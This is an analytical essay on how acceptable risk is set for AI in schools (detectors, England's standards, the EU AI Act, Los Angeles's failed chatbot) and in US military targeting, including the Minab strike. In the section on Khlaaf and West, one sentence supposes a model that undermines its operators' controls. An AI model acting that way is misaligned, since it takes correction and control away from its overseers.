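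A university could check such a cap itself. If it ran 3,000 essays written before ChatGPT through a detector and got no flags, it could be 95% confident that the false positive rate on such essays was below 0.1%. At that rate, the detector in the worked example would wrongly flag about one student instead of nine. The university should check essays by non-native speakers separately, and repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model, as Turnitin did in October 2026.

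Students should have a say in the cap, and they are much easier to consult than hospital patients. Honest students can be harmed both by false accusations and by having to compete with classmates who cheat. A student who would accept a 1% risk of an awkward conversation might not accept a 1% risk of a zero, so the university would have to decide what happens to flagged students before asking them what risk they would accept.

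The university would also have to decide how much AI help it allows. Old essays were written without AI, so a detector could pass the test and still flag most students who had used AI to polish their prose. If the university permits polishing, those flags are errors too, and the test should include polished essays.

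## Public rules for AI in classrooms: England's product standards and the EU's AI Act

A university that distrusts Turnitin's error rate can test the detector on old essays or switch it off. A primary school choosing an AI tutor for eight-year-olds has younger users and fewer experts than a university. England's Department for Education has written standards for such products, and the EU's AI Act treats some of them as high-risk. Neither specifies an acceptable failure rate. In the US, states and school districts mostly decide for themselves. Los Angeles, the country's second-largest district, paid about $3 million for a chatbot and switched it off three months after launch.

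### What England expects of a product

The first version of the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2025) set out results for developers to achieve and let them choose the methods. The department revised it in January 2026, renaming its "expectations" as "standards" and adding much more detail about how a product should behave.

| Area | What a product should do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
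| Filtering | Block harmful content throughout a conversation, including in images, other languages and misspelled words | How much may get through |
| Monitoring | Record pupils' prompts and the replies, and alert staff to possible danger | How many false alarms are tolerable |
| Testing | Work consistently in tests with a realistic range of users, repeated before each new version | How many tests, and what counts as a pass |
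| Privacy | Follow data protection law and collect no personal data for commercial purposes without a lawful basis | Whether the monitoring collects more than a school needs |
| Cognitive development | Offer hints before answers, and report when pupils hand their thinking over to the software | What counts as a genuine attempt |
| Emotional development | Avoid posing as a person, and end sessions that exceed a time limit | How many minutes to allow |

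The standards apply to companies that supply schools and colleges in England. A company that builds an AI tutor on another developer's model must still assure the school that the whole product complies. Fewer standards apply to a lesson planner that only teachers use.

The standards are guidance, although Parallel Parliament's *Schools* records a minister telling Parliament that they set out safeguards "AI developers must meet". They contain no penalties and name no body to inspect products. A company doesn't need the Department's permission to sell a product, whereas the maker of a medical device may need the FDA's. Some of the standards overlap with laws that bind companies, such as data protection law and the Online Safety Act, which have their own regulators.

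Companies can therefore certify themselves. Teachmate (2026), which reports that 2,300 schools use its software for teachers, published a table explaining how it meets each standard. Its chief executive and its head of technology had helped the Department develop and refine the standards. A school can question the specific claims in such a table, but they are still the vendor's own account.

Davies (2026) writes in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* that many of the revision's changes reflect discussions with students in a project called Have Your Say. He suspects that many tools now in schools don't yet meet the new standards.

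### What a head teacher has to judge

Suppose 1,000 pupils each send an AI tutor 20 messages a week for 39 weeks, or 780,000 messages a year. If one message in 1,000 would produce something harmful without a filter, that makes 780 harmful responses a year. A filter that stops 99% of them lets about eight through, while one that stops 90% lets through 78. The vendor of either filter could call it "effective" and "reliable", the words in the standards, and the head teacher would have to decide whether it was good enough.

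If a teacher tried 300 harmful prompts and the filter stopped them all, the school could be 95% confident that the filter misses fewer than about 1% of similar prompts. At three minutes per prompt, the test would take 15 hours, and pupils would still think of prompts that the teacher hadn't. It would be far more efficient if the Department tested each product once and published the results. Parallel Parliament's *Young People* (2026) records that in March 2026 a minister announced plans for new education benchmarks. These could supply such results if they cover safety as well as teaching.

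Alerts are harder to judge than filters. The standards list signs of distress that a product should detect, including mentions of depression or anxiety, a sudden increase in requests for help and heavy use at night. A sixth-former revising for a psychology exam could show all of these in one evening without being in distress. If pupils have 5,000 sessions a week and the tutor raises a false alarm in one of every 1,000, the school's safeguarding lead will get five false alarms a week. At one in 100, the number rises to 50, but the more sensitive setting might also catch a pupil in real danger. Hospitals faced a similar choice with Epic's sepsis alerts, but they usually find out who had sepsis, and a school may never learn which pupils were in distress.

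Another minister, asked in April 2026 about AI features built into products such as Google Workspace, answered that any use by pupils "should be carefully considered and assessed" (Parallel Parliament's *Primary Education* (2026)). This leaves much of the assessment to schools. Oak National Academy, a public body that supplies lesson materials, writes that teachers, school leaders and IT staff can't reasonably be expected to follow every development in AI regulation.

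The meaning of the standards is also still being worked out. The University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* invites people to send in imagined products and conversations, which Oxford and the Department will use to illustrate the standards. Examples would help with a phrase such as "genuine learner attempt", which could be read to include a pupil typing "x = 7" at random.

### Whether AI tutors help pupils learn

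The rule about hints addresses a harm that filters cannot detect. A pupil who gets every answer from a chatbot may hand in perfect homework without learning anything, and nobody will notice until an exam.

The best evidence for the rule comes from a Turkish high school. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned classes totalling nearly 1,000 pupils to practise maths with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, with a version that gave hints instead of answers, or with only their books and notes. During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and pupils with the hint-giving version scored 127% higher.

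All the pupils then took an exam without AI. Those who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while those who had used the hint-giving tutor did about as well as the pupils without AI. The pupils who had learned less didn't realise it, so a school that surveyed them about the chatbot would have been misled.

This supports England's rule, with two reservations. First, the hint-giving tutor also had teachers' solutions and notes on common mistakes, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from withholding answers. Second, the tutor avoided the harm but didn't improve exam results, even though pupils who used it did more than twice as well in practice. A vendor's charts of rising practice scores are therefore poor evidence of learning.

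Other trials found gains. In *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning*, Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025) compared a carefully designed AI tutor with well-taught classes for 194 physics students at Harvard. The students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and in less time. But they were adults at a selective university, and the researchers tested them straight after each lesson.

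Google and Eedi, a maths teaching company, ran a trial with 165 pupils in five British secondary schools. Human tutors checked every message drafted by Google's model and approved 76% with little or no editing. Pupils who had this help solved 66% of the first problems on their next topic, compared with 61% for pupils whose tutors wrote everything themselves. The companies were testing their own products, and the result doesn't show what would happen without the human tutors. It is still a good reason not to assume that AI tutoring harms children.

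These experiments used models that are now old. A newer model makes fewer mistakes, which should make it a better tutor, but it can also do more of a pupil's homework. The design of the product probably matters at least as much as the model.

A single school can't determine whether an AI tutor slightly harms its pupils' learning. If the tutor moved an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 46th, a trial would need about 3,100 pupils to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, and more in practice because pupils in the same class share a teacher. England's standards expect developers to publish a plan, with review dates, for measuring the product's effect on children's development. They don't require a controlled trial or specify how much harm should lead a company to withdraw its product.

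### Which school systems the EU treats as high-risk

The EU's AI Act classifies AI by its purpose. In education, the high-risk uses are deciding who gets a place, evaluating what students have learned, deciding what level of education they can enter, and watching for cheating during tests. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* gives examples of uses that are high-risk and uses that are not.

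| Product | High-risk duties? |
|---|---|
| Software that proposes grades for exams or coursework | Yes |
| Learning assistant whose reports teachers use when deciding final grades | Yes |
| Learning companion for dyslexic pupils that doesn't affect grades | No |
| Software that watches for cheating during an exam | Yes |
| Software that an exam supervisor uses to confirm an existing suspicion | No, because a person noticed first |
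| Plagiarism check on homework | No |

An AI tutor that gave pupils every answer would therefore probably fall outside the high-risk rules, provided that no teacher used its output for grading. The boundary isn't entirely clear, because the Act's wording, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, covers systems that evaluate learning outcomes, "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process". Many AI tutors do something like that when they choose the next exercise.

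AI-writing detectors would probably be excluded too. The Commission excludes plagiarism checks because they analyse work that students wrote unsupervised and involve no live monitoring, and both reasons apply to detectors. Yet a false flag can lower a student's grade, just as a grading system's mistake can. The exemption for confirming a supervisor's suspicion is also doubtful, because a supervisor who already suspects a student may be especially ready to believe a result that supports the suspicion.

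The Act bans a few uses outright, including the use of AI in schools to infer pupils' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. Legislators themselves judged this risk unacceptable, but they left others to decide how much risk is acceptable in grading software.

### How a provider judges its own risk

Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider has to consider misuse as well as proper use, reduce the risks through design where that is technically feasible, and add controls for those it can't remove. It must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18. It must repeat this process for as long as the system is in use.

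The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider to take measures so that the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable". The sentence doesn't specify who judges this, but the provider must comply. The provider must also test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. The Act requires the provider to choose numerical thresholds before testing but doesn't supply any.

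Suppose two companies sell software that grades a national exam taken by 100,000 students. One allows up to 0.5% of students (500) to get the wrong grade, and the other accepts as many as 2% (2,000). Each company could argue that its limit was appropriate, perhaps because human examiners also disagree about essays, but the students would have no say in either limit.

For education systems, the provider also carries out the assessment that the Act requires before sale. It checks its own documents and procedures, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, the conformity mark also used on toys and kettles. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* describes such certification as a stand-in for trustworthiness that works only because regulators oversee it. The Act does not require an outside laboratory to test a grading system, though a parent who sees the mark might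 reasonably assume that one had.

The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write technical standards that will fill in some of the Act's detail. A provider that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in 2025 that 55% of the 143 members of the responsible committee came from companies or consultancies. Companies can pay people to do this slow, technical work, so their large share isn't surprising. Such a committee is well qualified to specify how to measure a grading error, but it has no special authority to decide how much error is acceptable.

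### Acceptable risk and trust

The European Commission wanted people to trust AI so that they would use it more. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) argue in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* that the Commission confused the trustworthiness of an AI system with the acceptability of its risks, and left developers to make most of the judgements about acceptability. They were writing about the 2021 proposal, but Article 9 of the final Act keeps the acceptability test.

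Laux and colleagues argue that an institution has to earn trust over time through checks, communication and accountability, so labelling a product before sale can't establish it. People may also have good reasons to distrust a system that experts have approved. For example, if teachers have long given lower marks to children from one neighbourhood, a grading system trained on those marks may repeat the pattern, and a parent there could distrust it without being misinformed. They add that citizens often can't refuse a public service that uses AI, and that the AI Act gives the people affected by a system's decisions no defined role. The Regulatory Review's *Is the Artificial Intelligence Act Trustworthy?* (2023) explains that Laux and colleagues favour a more participatory approach.

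Part of this criticism is easy to answer, because Article 9 requires continuous review, so the provider's work doesn't end when it attaches a label. But the provider does the reviewing and profits from a lenient limit, so the objection to letting the provider decide is more serious than the objection to the word "trustworthy".

Defenders of the Act reply that developers and standards bodies have the expertise. Public authorities would struggle to hire enough people to inspect every product before sale, much as the FAA would without Boeing's engineers. Once a product is on sale, authorities can also demand the provider's documents and order it to correct or withdraw the system if they find that it presents a risk, even if it complies with the Act. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

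This power is substantial because it lets a public authority overrule the company's judgement of acceptable risk. It works best when failures are visible. If the software gives 2,000 students in 500 schools the wrong grade and one in ten appeals successfully, only 200 errors would be discovered, fewer than one for every two schools. Most schools would see nothing unusual, and some students would lose their university places before an authority had pooled the appeals. An authority could reduce this problem by requiring providers to report successful appeals and by having independent examiners re-mark a random sample each year.

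None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect that July postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those in education, as the National Law Review reports. For AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives a date in August 2030 for certain systems that are intended for public authorities and already on the market when the duties begin, so a state school could be using an older grading product for years before its provider has to comply.

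The delay is justifiable because the technical standards weren't ready and companies would have had to guess what compliance meant. But it also means students will take their summer 2027 exams without these protections. Armed forces won't have to comply even after 2028, because the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

### What Los Angeles checked before it bought "Ed"

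England shares the decision with vendors, and the EU leaves it largely to providers. In the US, a school district usually makes it. The Los Angeles district wanted a "personal assistant" that could tell pupils and parents about grades, attendance and cafeteria menus, and guide pupils who were falling behind. No such product existed, so in 2023 the district hired AllHere, a small company in Boston, to build one called Ed. The contract was worth about $6 million.

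The district did make some checks. It held a competitive tender with three bidders, and its rules required a panel to score the bids, according to Government Technology's *FBI Raids LAUSD Superintendent's Home in AI-Related Probe*. The contract required AllHere to follow the district's security policies and barred it from storing pupils' data abroad without permission. The district also planned to introduce Ed in stages, starting with 100 priority schools.

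It is less clear whether anyone examined AllHere's ability to do the work. The company was best known for sending automated text messages to families and had little experience with AI. A senior official later defended the choice by pointing to favourable press coverage of the company. LAist's *Communities demand transparency after Ed, LAUSD’s AI chatbot, fails* reports that when AllHere ran out of money, a spokesperson said the district had not been "made aware of any red flags". A buyer should look for warning signs itself before entrusting a company with its pupils' records.

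The contract's promises about data also needed checking. *Whistleblower* (Keierleber, 2024) reports allegations by Chris Whiteley, a former senior engineer at AllHere, that Ed put pupils' personal information into every prompt, even when it wasn't relevant, and that seven out of eight requests went to servers abroad. The superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that AllHere had denied the allegations. If Whiteley was right, an independent engineer with access to the code could have found the problem before the launch.

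The district also lacked good evidence that Ed would help anyone learn. Carvalho told the audience at the March 2024 launch, "We know it will succeed". Yasemin Copur-Gencturk, an education professor at the University of Southern California, told LAist that there was no evidence for the district's claim that the tool could promote academic recovery. The district would not answer questions about the chatbot's performance or how many people had used it, according to The Markup's *California’s Two Biggest School Districts Botched AI deals* (2024).

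AllHere furloughed most of its staff in June 2024. The district then rightly turned off the chatbot because nobody at the company was left to supervise it. AllHere went bankrupt, and prosecutors charged its founder with defrauding investors, which she denies. The district maintains that it received the services it paid for. In February 2026 the FBI searched Carvalho's home and office in an investigation that news reports linked to the contract. He denied wrongdoing and had not been charged with a crime when he resigned in June, according to *Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief’s Departure* (Peetz Stephens, Prothero and Vilcarino, 2026).

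Outsiders still can't fully judge the district's checks. Keierleber and Moore (2026), in *AllHere Set Meeting With LAUSD Leaders Months Before Landing $6.2M Chatbot Deal*, report that their news organisation asked in September 2024 for the district's records of how it evaluated AllHere. Seventeen months later, the district wrote to ask whether the organisation still wanted the records. Carvalho also promised a task force to find out what went wrong, but it had published nothing by March 2026.

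England's current standards, if enforced, would have caught some of the problems with Ed. They call for a data protection assessment and tests with realistic users. They also call for developers to avoid names and characters that suggest a person, whereas Ed was a smiling cartoon sun that Carvalho promised was "going to fall in love with you". The standards don't cover whether a supplier can stay in business. The EU's high-risk duties might not have applied to Ed, because it answered questions about grades rather than awarding them.

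### Whether districts can do this alone

California's education department told Keierleber that it had no authority to decide which AI programs a district could use. There is a case for leaving that decision to districts, which know their pupils and answer to local voters. When Los Angeles made a poor choice of chatbot, other districts in the state didn't have to use it.

But a local board can only control products it knows about. In San Diego, board members were reportedly unaware that the district had bought software that suggests grades for writing assignments. The software was part of a larger contract with the publisher Houghton Mifflin, which the board had approved without discussion along with more than 70 other items. A teacher who liked the tool said it sometimes gave students the wrong grade. The EU would treat the same software as high-risk.

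Alix Gallagher, who studies education policy at Stanford, told The Markup that it was "close to impossible" for districts, especially small ones, to keep up. She wants state officials or trusted non-profit organisations to help determine which tools are reliable. A state could test a product's filter and data handling once on behalf of all its districts, and each district could then decide whether to use it. The state would still have to choose a pass mark, or publish the results and let districts choose their own.

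In April 2026 the elected Los Angeles school board responded to parents' worries about technology by voting to cap screen time in each grade. Schools can measure whether they are meeting the caps, but the caps don't distinguish between an AI tutor that makes pupils think and one that does their work for them.

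## How the US military decides that a system is safe enough

The EU's AI Act excludes purely military systems, and no outside regulator approves the US armed forces' weapons. The Department of Defense sets most of its own safety rules. The main one for engineers is MIL-STD-882, a standard that ranks each risk and sets how senior an official must be to accept it, but does not rule out any level of risk.

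### A table and a signature

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the fifth revision of the standard, tells engineers to list a system's hazards and rate each one for severity and probability. A "catastrophic" hazard could kill someone, disable them totally and permanently, do significant irreversible environmental damage or cost at least $10 million. A "critical" one could cause a permanent partial disability, put three people in hospital or cost at least $1 million. Below these are "marginal" hazards, which could cost someone a day's work, and "negligible" ones. The two ratings together give the level of risk:

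| Probability | Chance of a mishap | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Less than 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

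The numbers are only guidance. A committee chose them, and the figure of one in a million came from munitions work, where it had seemed too small to achieve. It is 1,000 times as high as civil aviation's limit for catastrophic failures, but that limit is per flight hour, and a military program can use missile firings, miles or years instead.

Under Pentagon rules from 2015, a program manager can accept a medium or low risk. Only a program executive officer can accept a serious risk, and only the top acquisition official of the service, such as the Army or Navy, can accept a high one. A representative of the system's users also has to agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. These rules are clearer about who decides than some AI companies' frameworks, such as Google DeepMind's, which leaves the decision to an unnamed "governance function". If a weapon kills the wrong people, investigators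 can find out which official accepted the risk and what the engineers had told that official.

The standard defines an acceptable risk as one that the appropriate official is willing to accept without further safeguards, so that official decides how much risk is too much. Civilians near a target have no representative, although the system's users do.

The Pentagon added civilian harm to the standard in September 2023. Two Pentagon safety officials, DeLuca and Vega (2024), report in their presentation *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* that programs must now identify requirements for limiting civilian harm and pass them on to contractors. In *MIL-STD-882E* (2024), they report that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, and that the Air Force would write a new edition if the Pentagon decided to keep the standard. The Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023),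 the version with the civilian-harm change, was still current in June 2026.

### A targeting aid that picks the wrong building

Suppose a language model reads intelligence reports and recommends buildings to strike. It mistakes a clinic or another civilian building for a weapons store in one of every 500 recommendations. Analysts check every recommendation and catch 90% of these mistakes, so one recommendation in 5,000 leads to a strike on a civilian building.

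The severity is "catastrophic" because someone could die. The table has no higher category, so a building with one caretaker inside gets the same severity rating as a full school. A probability of one in 5,000 falls in the "remote" band, which makes the risk "serious", and a program executive officer can accept it.

If the analysts are in a hurry and catch only 40% of the mistakes, about one recommendation in 830 leads to such a strike. That rate counts as "occasional", which makes the risk high, so a different official has to sign even though the model is the same.

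Whether the hazard is counted by campaign or by recommendation matters just as much. At the original rate of one strike on a civilian building per 5,000 recommendations, a campaign with 1,000 recommendations has an 18% chance of at least one such strike. The hazard is therefore "frequent" and the risk high if the unit is a campaign, but the hazard is "remote" and the risk serious if the unit is a recommendation. The standard allows either unit, so whoever picks it can affect how senior the decision-maker has to be.

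All of this assumes that somebody knows the model's error rate. As with the hospital summaries, confirming a rate below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 realistic test cases without a wrongful strike, and confirming a rating of "improbable" would take about three million. The military would also have to know what the building really was in each case.

Even a good test might not predict the error rate in the next war. The buildings may look different, the satellite images may be older, and an enemy who learns what the model looks for can try to fool it. A program office without good data could guess, and "remote" is a tempting choice because that category covers rates that differ by up to a factor of 1,000.

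### What the standard does when nobody knows the failure rate

MIL-STD-882 acknowledges the problem. It calls estimating the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best", and doesn't allow engineers to base the estimate on historical data. Instead, it asks how much the software controls. More control means more checks, and a program that doesn't complete them has to record a particular level of risk. These are the rules for software whose failure could kill someone:

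| What the software does | Minimum checks, besides in-depth safety testing | Recorded risk if the checks are incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Acts alone, or leaves just enough time for a safeguard to intervene | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code | High |
| Needs someone to complete its command, or informs critical decisions, with several independent backups | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design | Serious |
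| Informs decisions, but nobody has to act to avoid a mishap | Analysis of requirements and architecture | Medium |

Recording missing evidence as risk is a good rule because it stops a program from treating a lack of known failures as proof of safety. Hospitals could use the same rule for AI tools that they haven't tested.

The rule has two weaknesses when applied to language models. First, a model's behaviour comes mainly from billions of numbers learned in training, so engineers could complete the strictest checks on all of its code and still not know how often it will misidentify a building.

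Second, a program could argue that its targeting aid belongs in the last row because analysts make the decisions. If the program then skipped the checks, it would record only a medium risk, which the program manager could accept. A careful reviewer should reject that argument because a wrong recommendation can kill people unless an analyst notices it. Analysts with a long list of targets might check no more carefully than the junior doctors at NYU Langone did.

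The standard's appendix gives a better way to think about the analysts. It suggests rating the risk from a software defect by how many independent safeguards or human actions remain to prevent a catastrophe. The risk is serious if one remains, medium if two do, and low if three do. A program could add a second safeguard by checking every target against a list of protected sites. But if that list and the model rely on the same outdated records, the two safeguards aren't independent, and the lower rating would be wrong.

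### Autonomous weapons and "appropriate" human judgment

A separate Department of Defense rule, Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. They must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The military must also show that each weapon works reliably under realistic conditions, and operators must follow the laws of war.

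Some autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. A 2023 update to the Pentagon's guidance clarified which ones. In a Department of Defense article, one official called the update "a clarification, not a major change". DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that the update also created a working group to support the reviews.

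The directive doesn't define "appropriate", as the Arms Control Association points out. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the update for failing to clarify this and other ambiguities. Some flexibility is reasonable, because a ship's crew may have seconds to stop an incoming missile while planners may have days to study a building. A rule strict enough for the planners could keep the crew from stopping the missile in time. But the Pentagon could have set different rules for the two situations. Because it didn't, the reviewing officials decide case by case how much human judgment is enough, and the public may never learn what they decided.

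The directive also defines failure partly by the Pentagon's own rules. Its definition of an "unintended engagement", as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, includes collateral damage beyond what the laws of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. A strike that kills civilians within those limits therefore does not count as this kind of failure.

The directive also excludes systems that aren't weapons. A language model that recommends a target for someone else to attack would probably need no senior review under it, even though a mistake by the model could kill as many people as one by an autonomous missile. The boundary is in dispute. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, July 2026) still called for updated definitions and described a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

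There will probably be more such weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, and an internal memo set near-term deadlines for it two months later (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

The Pentagon has reduced its capacity for independent testing. Its Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation reports to the defense secretary and Congress on whether weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered cuts that would shrink the office from 94 people to about 45, arguing that some of its work was redundant. Three months earlier, the Pentagon had issued a guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems, according to DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log*. A guidebook is useful, but the FAA's experience with Boeing suggests that someone independent of the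 program still has to check the results.

### Have AI companies weakened military safety?

Khlaaf and West, both of the AI Now Institute, argued in April 2025 that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations have taken over the language of safety engineering and changed its meaning. They call this "safety revisionism" and worry that officials will approve a system because it seems to meet standards it hasn't met.

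Khlaaf and West's main example is the safety case, which in engineering is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. A safety case for the targeting aid might claim that it picks a civilian building less than once in 10,000 recommendations when trained analysts use images from the past week, and include the tests that support the claim. According to Khlaaf and West, AI companies use the term for much broader claims, such as that a model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe". They also object that Google DeepMind used a safety case to set a target, when its purpose is to show that a system meets an existing one.

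They make a similar complaint about "red-teaming". In computer security, a red team stages an attack to see whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI companies use the term to mean probing a model for harmful answers, which they then try to prevent. This can make a chatbot safer, but it can't measure how often the chatbot would misidentify a building in Iran.

Khlaaf and West's strongest point is that a general test can't show that a model is fit for a specific military task. Aviation authorities, for example, certify a particular type of aircraft rather than vehicles in general. The Pentagon's Task Force Lima was supposed to work out how to evaluate language models for defence, but Khlaaf and West criticise it for testing broad capabilities instead. The Pentagon then set up a unit for rapid experimentation.

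They also describe an Israeli algorithm that used mobile phone data to estimate how many civilians were in a part of Gaza. The method missed people whose phones were off and children without phones. Even if the software counted phones accurately, a commander who relied on it could have believed that a full primary school was almost empty.

Other parts of their argument are weaker. Although new uses of "safety case" cause confusion, the companies' broad claims can matter to an army too, because a model that undermined its operators' controls would be dangerous in any role. Khlaaf and West also describe MIL-STD-882 as defining thresholds for acceptable risk, but it ranks risks and leaves acceptance to officials. AI companies may have weakened the methods for showing that a system is safe, but there was no publicly agreed limit on mistaken targets for them to weaken.

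Khlaaf and West want legislatures, courts and civil society to deliberate on how many deaths are acceptable and whose safety counts, and they concede that this could take decades. Congress would have some difficulty setting an explicit number, because much of the evidence is secret and members might not want to vote for any rate of civilian deaths. It could more easily require precautions, for example by banning strikes on AI-recommended buildings unless an analyst has checked a recent image. The residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, also chose to require precautions when they considered recombinant DNA research.

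### The case for moving faster

Supporters of rapid adoption reply that delay also kills people, and that adversaries will not wait for the US to finish testing. Vice President JD Vance said in 2025 that countries would win the AI future by building, not by "hand-wringing about safety". In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon said that moving too slowly is riskier than using imperfectly aligned AI, which doesn't always do what people intend. As early as 2012, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, urged it to "more aggressively use autonomy in military missions".

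The argument is persuasive for some defensive weapons. In November 2026, Hegseth issued guidance to reform the Pentagon's slow approvals of weapons that stop drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Suppose such a weapon would save five soldiers a month. During six more months of testing, 30 soldiers would die whom the weapon would have saved. If the tests had a 10% chance of finding a fatal flaw, the flaw would have to kill more than 300 people for the delay to be worthwhile, and few drone defences could do that much damage.

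The calculation is different for a targeting aid because its errors kill people on the other side of the war, who have no say in how long the tests last. The same flaw can also affect hundreds of recommendations before anyone notices. And the military doesn't always have to choose between waiting and using an untested system. It could run the aid alongside its ordinary targeting process and hide the recommendations from commanders, much like the FDA's "shadow deployment". Analysts could then compare the aid's recommendations with the ordinary process's targets during the war.

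Khlaaf and West argue that haste could help adversaries, because commercial models offer new ways to steal data or sabotage a system. The Navy's chief information officer, Jane Rathbun, warned that such models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operations. An army could lose battles by adopting AI late or by using AI that an enemy has learned to fool. Which danger is greater depends on the system, so a general appeal to competition with China is not a good reason to skip a particular test.

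In *The Role of "Everyone Else" in the International Effort Toward Responsible AI*, Conn (2025) writes that militaries are among the most cautious adopters of new technology because lives depend on it, and that companies could learn from their standards. But Conn acknowledges that militaries may deploy weapons too quickly in wartime, when targeting mistakes are most likely to kill civilians.

### Maven and the school at Minab

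On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths. "How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI" (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that about 120 children were killed, and that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system made by Palantir, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

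Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). According to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), officials involved in an internal Pentagon review told Bloomberg that the causes included flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. The title is overstated, since the Pentagon has not publicly assigned blame.

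Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to "Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery" (Outlook India, September 2026). This could be true even if Maven recommended the school. If the military's records still listed the site as a military one, Maven may have processed them as it was supposed to, just as MCAS did what Boeing designed it to do. In that case, the software would have been reliable but unsafe to use with those records.

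Anthropic's Claude was reportedly running inside Maven at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike ("Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...", The Next Web, June 2026). A developer that doesn't know how a customer used its model can't easily judge whether the use was safe.

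David Petraeus, a retired general, also believes that a human made the final decision. That matters legally, but it is little evidence that the target was checked well. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Twenty teams working in parallel would have had about 29 minutes for each target, though planners may have studied many of them before the war. A person could make the final decision after reading a summary based on an old photograph and never learn that the building is now a school. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reports that a Ukrainian drone developer saw a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in the strike.

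The military opened an investigation into the Iran school strike in March and interviewed service members who were involved. A related intelligence review was late, according to CNN reporting cited by the Jerusalem Post (*Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). Lawmakers demanded the findings of the investigation in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had still not released them by November 26, almost nine months after the strike.

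Nine months isn't unusually long for a complex investigation. The House committee took 18 months to investigate the 737 MAX, but it published its report, so outsiders could judge who was at fault. At Minab, responsibility could lie with one or more of the people who kept the target records, the officials who cut staff, the commander who approved the strike, and the companies that supplied the software.

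Requiring a named official to accept the risk should make that easier to sort out. If an official accepted the risk that Maven would recommend a civilian building as a target, the Pentagon should have a document with the official's name, the estimated probability and the safeguards meant to keep it low. If no such document exists, the military used the system without completing its own process. Either answer would help Congress decide what to change, but the public can't learn the answer from an unpublished review.

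### Limits that no official can waive

A Pentagon official can't make an unlawful attack lawful by accepting a risk under MIL-STD-882. The laws of war forbid attacks directed at civilians and require armed forces to take all feasible precautions to protect civilians. CNA's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* argues that debates about military AI have relatively neglected the second duty. AI could help to fulfil it, for example by warning an analyst that the only image of a building is five years old, or that a newer image than the one in use shows a playground.

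These laws don't set an acceptable error rate either. They prohibit attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and two honest commanders can disagree about what is excessive or feasible. This flexibility is hard to avoid because destroying a missile that is about to hit a city justifies more risk than destroying an empty barracks. It also means courts and investigators usually apply the limit after people have died. The UN mission cited grounds to believe that the Minab strike was a war crime. An honest mistake generally isn't a war crime, so any prosecution would have to examine what the attackers knew, including whether they knew their images were out of date.

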